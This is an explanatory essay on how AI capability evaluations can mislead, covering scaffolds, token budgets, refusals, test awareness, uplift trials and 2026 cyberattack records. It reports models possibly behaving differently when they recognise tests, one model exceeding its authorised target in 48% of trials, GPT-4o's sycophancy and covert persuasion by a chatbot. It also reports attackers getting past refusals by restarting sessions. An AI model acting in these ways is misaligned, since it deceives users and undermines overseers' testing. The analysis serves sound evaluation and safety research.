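The wording of the prompt now matters little on simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, tested an open OpenAI model on 198 graduate-level science questions with several prompts and settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

The scaffold around an agent can matter much more. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 731 programming tasks in two scaffolds. Terminus-2 offers only a command line, while Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent.

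| Model | Score in Terminus-2 | Score in Codex | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The smallest model scored 13 points below the largest in Terminus-2 but less than 3 points below it in Codex, so anyone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores would have badly underestimated it. But a developer's own set-up doesn't always produce a higher score. CAIS got 56.7% from Claude Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

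METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear benefit from specialised scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time and Codex only 14.5% of the time. METR suggested that the specialised scaffolds showed no clear benefit because companies build them for people who check in on the work, while its tests run without a user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply.

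Low scores can also come from technical faults. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off answers, which a careless tester would mark as wrong.

### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write during a task, much like a time limit in an exam. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of raising this limit. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

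The experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit any number of answers during a run. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. The table compares scores at the budget testers typically use with scores at the larger budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
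|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is imprecise because the team used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are also hard to interpret, since testers already use large token budgets on them. The HealthBench result is more informative. A token budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't limit the models' scores, though a different scaffold might still have raised them.

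Larger budgets have a clearer effect in cybersecurity. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

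AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of a larger token budget as a change in time horizon, meaning how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person about 12 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so models fail those first when the limit is low. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

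Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI's estimate of the rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at the larger budget. A tester who kept the old limit would underestimate both the newest models and how quickly models were improving.

A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's score. When METR increased Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. The original budget may already have been enough for most of METR's tasks.

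### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt would report a 10% success rate. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%, so an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts help less if the model tends to fail for the same reason each time. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts at each task leave its success rate at 10%. If it has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its success rate on a single attempt is also 10%, but ten attempts raise the share of tasks it solves at least once to about 45%. A tester can distinguish these cases by running every task several times and checking each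 task's success rate.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs, each with a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Using ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the last two benchmarks, a short run often ends before the model has made enough progress. The gain was generally smaller for newer models, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

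Counting a model as successful if any of its attempts works assumes that someone can recognise the one that worked. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, an attacker with ten answers and no way to tell which are right still has only a 10% chance when picking one at random. Attack code is easy to check, but checking a proposed step in making a biological weapon might take weeks of laboratory work, and a failed attempt could use up scarce materials or attract attention.

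In the experiment that allowed several answers in one run, being able to submit further answers raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from feedback on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically significant benefit on the other three benchmarks. Even without feedback, they gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

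Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and 10% succeed, a success costs $100 on average. This figure is more informative than the success rate for an attacker who can recognise success.

### Refusals, retraining and other models

A model may fail a test of a dangerous skill only because it refuses to answer, so counting refusals as failures can understate its ability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it estimates an upper limit on a model's biological ability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*.

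Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Its raw score is 50%, but OpenAI's method counts refusals as correct and gives 70%. If the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, its score would be 62.5%. The method is sensibly cautious, but it makes a model appear more capable merely because it refuses more often. The commentary suggests that this may explain the few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's biology scores.

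Evaluators can keep safeguards from lowering a model's score by testing a version without them. OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio found that the model was highly capable, but that changes from earlier models were mixed and showed no distinct jump.

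A model can also gain abilities from further training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Testing only the original version therefore reveals little about what a determined group could retrain it to do. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend that testers retrain such models to cause harm to see what they could do. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

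A tester who examines each model alone could miss what two models can do together. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds a scaffold for a weaker one. The scaffold can add intermediate steps or process the weaker model's inputs and outputs. The stronger model practises on a random 2% of a benchmark and can revise the scaffold repeatedly before the final test on the full benchmark.

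### Leaked answers and tests that are too easy or too hard

Some evaluation faults raise scores. Contamination happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from public websites. Answers can also leak during the test. CAIS found agents retrieving the published fix for a bug from the project's history, so it hid that history and blocked the relevant websites.

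Leaked answers on a test of a dangerous skill usually cause a false alarm, because they make the model look more capable than it is. On a test of safe behaviour, they cause false reassurance. Leaks can also hide progress. If an old model scored 80% partly from memory and a new one scores 82% from skill alone, the improvement in skill looks smaller than it is.

A saturated test, on which models already score close to full marks, can't measure further improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Comparing models on such a test can give false reassurance, because a later model could be much better at hacking and still score 100%. A developer who argues that a new model is safe because it barely improved on the last one needs results from tests that left room for improvement.

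Saturation also makes time horizons uncertain. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its hacking suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could not measure how long their horizons were. METR had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. A reply to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* accepted that the model's true horizon was longer than METR's tasks could accurately measure.

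A test that is too hard can give false reassurance, because when every model scores near zero, a tester can't tell whether the next one is close to succeeding. Models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected it to resist AI for several years. According to Grey and Segerie, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% a couple of months later. Easier versions of the same tasks would help to show how close a model is to succeeding.

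### When a model recognises a test

Testers want a model to behave in a test as it would in use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) notes that models now tell the two apart more often. A good result could therefore mean either that the model generally behaves well or that it behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, though the ability to tell them apart doesn't prove that models behave differently in tests.

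When models recognise that they are being tested, the results of propensity tests suffer most, because these tests are meant to predict what a model will choose to do. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 trials but shows signs of recognising 200 of them as tests. If only the other 100 are good evidence about ordinary use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 1% to 3%. The bound could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, for instance if it treats an artificial scenario as a game.

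OpenAI has qualified some of its own results partly for this reason. In one test of whether a model would exceed its instructions when a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests. It added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The fall from 48% to zero is still evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the failure rate in use is zero.

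The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists developing tests that remain informative even when a model recognises that it is being tested as a research priority. Until such tests exist, developers can compare test results with records of ordinary use after a model is released.

### Strong elicitation with a safety margin

A developer can accept that every score is a lower bound and still argue that a model is incapable of something. It has to try hard to bring out the model's best performance, then show that this falls well short of the level needed to cause harm, for example by using the easier tasks that Clymer and colleagues recommend. Demanding proof that a capability is absent would be absurd, because it would rule out inability claims for even the weakest models.

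The gap between a model's measured ability and what an attack requires has to be larger than the improvement known to come from better elicitation. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 14 hours, and a model has a 2-hour horizon with 2.5 million tokens. That sevenfold gap is about the size of the increase AISI found from raising the token budget alone. It would be much more convincing if the tester had measured the horizon with 50 million tokens and found that larger budgets brought no further improvement. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks.

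The results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more convincing evidence of a capability limit. On AISI's simulated network attack, it stopped improving well before it had used 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues thought it had probably reached the limit of its ability. A better scaffold might still have helped, but a larger token budget probably would not.

The margin also has to allow for techniques that improve after the test. When Epoch AI moved its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark to a better scaffold, improved test environments and new token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger difference on the same benchmark, with estimates for Claude Sonnet 3.5 of 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. If someone later finds a way to double a model's score, the developer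 can stop hosting the model but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Outsiders also need to be able to check how hard a developer tried to raise the score, since a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to look for a higher one. They would need the token budgets, the number of attempts, the results for each task and access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. For models that people might download or steal, outsiders would also need results after retraining.

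In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR judged that further development would pose low risk from the threats it examined if trends held. It built in a margin by extrapolating the model's time horizon aggressively over the next six months. But it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation, and it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend.

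## Trials that compare test scores with real effects

Better elicitation brings a score closer to what a model can do by itself, but misuse usually also involves a person, who has to ask the right questions, judge the answers and act on them. Researchers need trials with people to find out whether a high score leads to a large uplift. Recent trials in biology and persuasion suggest that it does only in some cases.

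### Virology questions and laboratory work

In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of written questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even in their own specialities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get many answers wrong.

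Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models had no safety filters. Participants worked without an instructor for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged their results didn't know which group each participant was in.

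The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus. In the table, a risk ratio is the success rate with language models divided by the success rate without them.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
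| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the results | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

The secondary results slightly favour the models. People with access to them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But the only statistically significant difference in success rates comes from an analysis that leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, which weakens random assignment's protection against bias. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after seeing that few people had finished.

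Most experts had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the main outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of people with language models and 12% of those without would succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

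The benchmark therefore looks like a false alarm about what novices could do in a laboratory with the models of mid-2025. One reason may be that experts wrote its questions, whereas a novice may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. About 40% of the participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

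High scores were a better guide to work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, including the virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them.

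*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests, based on these two trials, that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That seems plausible, but the trials also differed in their participants and tasks, and the digital trial used the kind of question that the models already answered well.

### How the laboratory trial could reassure falsely

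Only nine people completed the three core tasks, so chance had a large influence on the main result. If two more people with language models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher success rate. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, would mean that the models raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair if "large" means the 27% that forecasters expected, but a rise to 17% would still be serious.

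The researchers had planned for many more successes. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real increase from a success rate of p₁ to p₂, with a one-sided 5% significance test, a trial needs approximately this many people in each group:

n ≈ 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Hong and colleagues had assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. For those rates, the formula gives about 72 people per group, which is close to the number they recruited. With a starting rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds would raise the rate to only about 12.3%. Their trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting an increase that small, and a trial with a 90% chance would need well over 400 people per group.

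The result is also specific to the models of mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The models of 2026 gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. If wrong answers were a major obstacle, newer models may have removed part of it, even if novices' manual skills haven't improved. Better advice might still make little difference to someone who can't carry it out, and only another trial could show how much it helps.

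Experts might also get more out of the same models, because they can spot bad advice and ask more precise questions. The trial is therefore little evidence of what a trained team could do with a late-2026 model such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic placed below its CB-2 threshold. But the trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified certain tasks and didn't require anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

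The trial did change opinions about risk. Parry and colleagues had also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction is reasonable, since the trial was evidence against a very large effect. But an outbreak in 2028 would involve that year's models, and the forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their findings about wrong advice.

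### Open and covert persuasion

The two main persuasion studies of 2026 measured changes in people's opinions, and both found that models can be highly persuasive. But they reached very different conclusions about risk because they put the models in different situations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1–6.1). In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, although participants could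 give at most a £1 bonus.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, this fell to about 12 and their advantage over the debaters disappeared. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

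In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that argues covertly during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one of three groups used a version that argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

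| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the opinion scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, and both changes are toward the position the chatbot argued for. The two models behind the chatbot had large effects when Velez and colleagues tested them in open conversations about the same policy, so a lack of ability can't explain the small covert effect.

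The chatbot's main difficulty was getting a chance to argue. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never encountered it. After five weeks, about two thirds had not encountered it, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did bring up the policy, it typically wrote 54 words about it in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, a passing mention gives it little chance to persuade.

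Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, because even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain some of the rest, because people gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert argument. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people may have differed from the others, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

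The same persuasive ability therefore creates very different risks when it is used covertly and when it is used in open conversation. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and covert arguments move their opinions by 1 percentage point on average, changing about 100,000 people's positions. Open conversations with a 21-point effect would change as many if about 480,000 users, or 5%, took part. A political campaign that texts voters might get that many people to take part, while a company trying to influence its users secretly would have to push harder and risk discovery. Even the restrained covert version made people slightly more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to recommend it.

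A high persuasion score is thus a reasonable warning about open campaigns but nearly a false alarm about covert arguments of this kind. Covert arguments still pose some risk, because a 1-point change could decide a close election. The experiment could also have underestimated the effect a company might have if it trained a model specifically to persuade or kept trying for years.

### Exploiting software flaws and finding them

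Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. Most attacks require both skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3–13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. The two models had looked similar in earlier comparisons, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. Harder benchmarks later showed a large gap between the models, so the earlier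 comparisons had given false reassurance about how much models had improved at exploitation.

The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 major organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical period of 2025. This coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to secure their software. A large increase in spending could have produced many more discoveries even with an older model. Bengio and colleagues report in the Singapore Consensus that new capabilities increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, but the same doubt applies to that figure.

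Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AI tools were already good at finding flaws. But those tools had already searched curl, so Mythos Preview may have found little because little was left. A better test would give an older and a newer model the same budget to search the same software, then compare how many genuine flaws each found and how many hours people spent checking its reports. Mythos Preview's reports might require less checking, since it can confirm that a flaw is real by exploiting it.

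The distinction affects the risk because once a company announces a flaw, attackers no longer need to find it, and a model that is good at exploitation could help them attack anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. But a score for exploitation is weak evidence of whether the attack would succeed against an alert defender. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Answering that question would require records of real attacks.

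### What trials and benchmarks cost

Trials with people can cost less than benchmarks. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote in a February post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million. That compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The greater difficulty is the work involved, since setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year.

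| | Benchmark | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|
| Use with a new model | Run the same questions again | Usually recruit and supervise new participants |
| Realism | Omits the user and often the practical work | Includes the user, but often with harmless stand-in tasks |
| Statistical power | Many questions and repeated runs are cheap | Each extra result needs another person's time |

Recruitment can be a large part of the work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an uplift trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. They still tested a model before its release, which shows that a trial doesn't have to come too late.

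Neither method can be fully realistic for weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain in the International AI Safety Report that a realistic study might break the law or reveal dangerous information, so researchers substitute tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. But benchmarks can move closer to practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data instead of the tidy images from published papers. These tasks test a skill that the older written questions may miss, but they still don't involve a person doing the lab work.

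Developers launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, so its result applied to models that people were already replacing. The delay matters less if a trial finds a large uplift, because newer and more capable models will probably help at least as much unless their safeguards are stronger. A finding of no uplift goes out of date much faster, since the next model may correct the mistakes that held participants back.

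Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. If several trials showed how much people's success rises with a model's benchmark score, a developer could estimate a new model's uplift from its score. One trial provides only one data point, and many benchmarks are already saturated, so developers would need more trials and harder questions.

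Righetti's approach assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial finds a danger after release, the developer of a hosted model can strengthen its safeguards, although some misuse may already have happened. The approach doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Their developers would need the trial results, or a wide safety margin, before releasing a model.

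## Records of harm from AI systems in use

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the new version was too flattering. According to VentureBeat (2025), users found that it praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

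### What OpenAI checked before the update

A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the checks the update had gone through. One was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
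| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted.

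A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so testing more users would only have measured more precisely how much they liked it. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes helped cause the problem. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to revealing the mistake.

OpenAI had good numbers, but its testers were vaguely uneasy. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. Managers at Texas City also had warnings that conflicted with a good indicator, but those warnings were far more specific. OpenAI's testers had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. Testers may have felt similar unease before harmless updates too, so it is hard to say how much weight this unease deserved at the time.

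Once the update was in use, OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found the problem quickly because it was common and easy for users to see. Users are unlikely to report a wrong answer they believe, or help they wanted with a weapon. OpenAI's account also documents bad behaviour more than harm, since it gives no figure for how many people acted on bad advice.

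Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results were good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to try some updates on volunteers first. The new tests mainly guard against a repeat of the same failure. The other changes could catch problems that no test covers yet, if managers are willing to delay a release because of a tester's impression.

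### The rise in cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the victims are usually not the model's users, so investigators have to work out afterwards whether an attacker used AI. On 24 November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Their post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), was about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents look for weaknesses in a target and try to exploit them. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences.

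Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that AI attack frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

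The rise was much sharper in Japan. Its Personal Information Protection Commission received 2,094 reports of data breaches between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The table uses monthly figures from Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026). The April–June figure is the total minus the figures for the later months.

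| Period in 2026 | Breach reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April–June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the rate in spring, but the number of separate attacks may have risen much less. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) explains that an attack on one cloud provider can affect many companies, each of which may file a report. The figures also don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI.

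Security companies also reported more work. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 firms, which reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%. Some firms had to refuse new clients. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) gives the example of Sygnia, an Israeli company that reached its limit on 29 October. Once a firm is full, its caseload will understate any further rise in attacks. However, these firms sell protection against attacks, the sample is small, and Kobie notes that not all security companies agree that they are struggling to keep up.

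Together, these records are good evidence that attacks increased in autumn 2026, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase AI caused. The NCSC found the frameworks easy to detect because they generate so much activity, which makes its attribution more credible for attacks that used them. Investigators could still miss an attacker who used AI without generating much activity, or mistake ordinary automated scanning for the work of an AI agent.

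### Cheap access and better tools

The attackers did not need the best models. The NCSC said they were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that many attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that if a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions. After 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw that gave it a way into a database.

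A simple formula shows how attacks can multiply without a more capable model:

breaches = attackers × targets per attacker × success rate per target

Suppose 100 attackers each try 20 targets a month by hand and break into 5% of them, causing 100 breaches. Cheap agents then attract another 100 attackers and let each of the 200 try 500 targets a month. Even if they break into only 1% of these, they will cause 1,000 breaches, ten times as many as before. A hacking benchmark measures something like the success rate, so its score could fall while the harm grows.

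Hacking tests may not measure some of the abilities that help attackers. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes part of the rise to AI removing a language barrier that had made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign attackers. If that is right, AI's ordinary ability to translate increased the risk of hacking.

Capability still matters, but the relevant score is that of the best model attackers can easily get, which may score well below the best model in existence. Lawfare argues that open-weight models have become extremely useful for cyberattacks. It cites a safety evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, released about two months earlier, and GPT-5.2, released about six weeks earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A leading model's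 score can therefore indicate what cheap models will soon be able to do.

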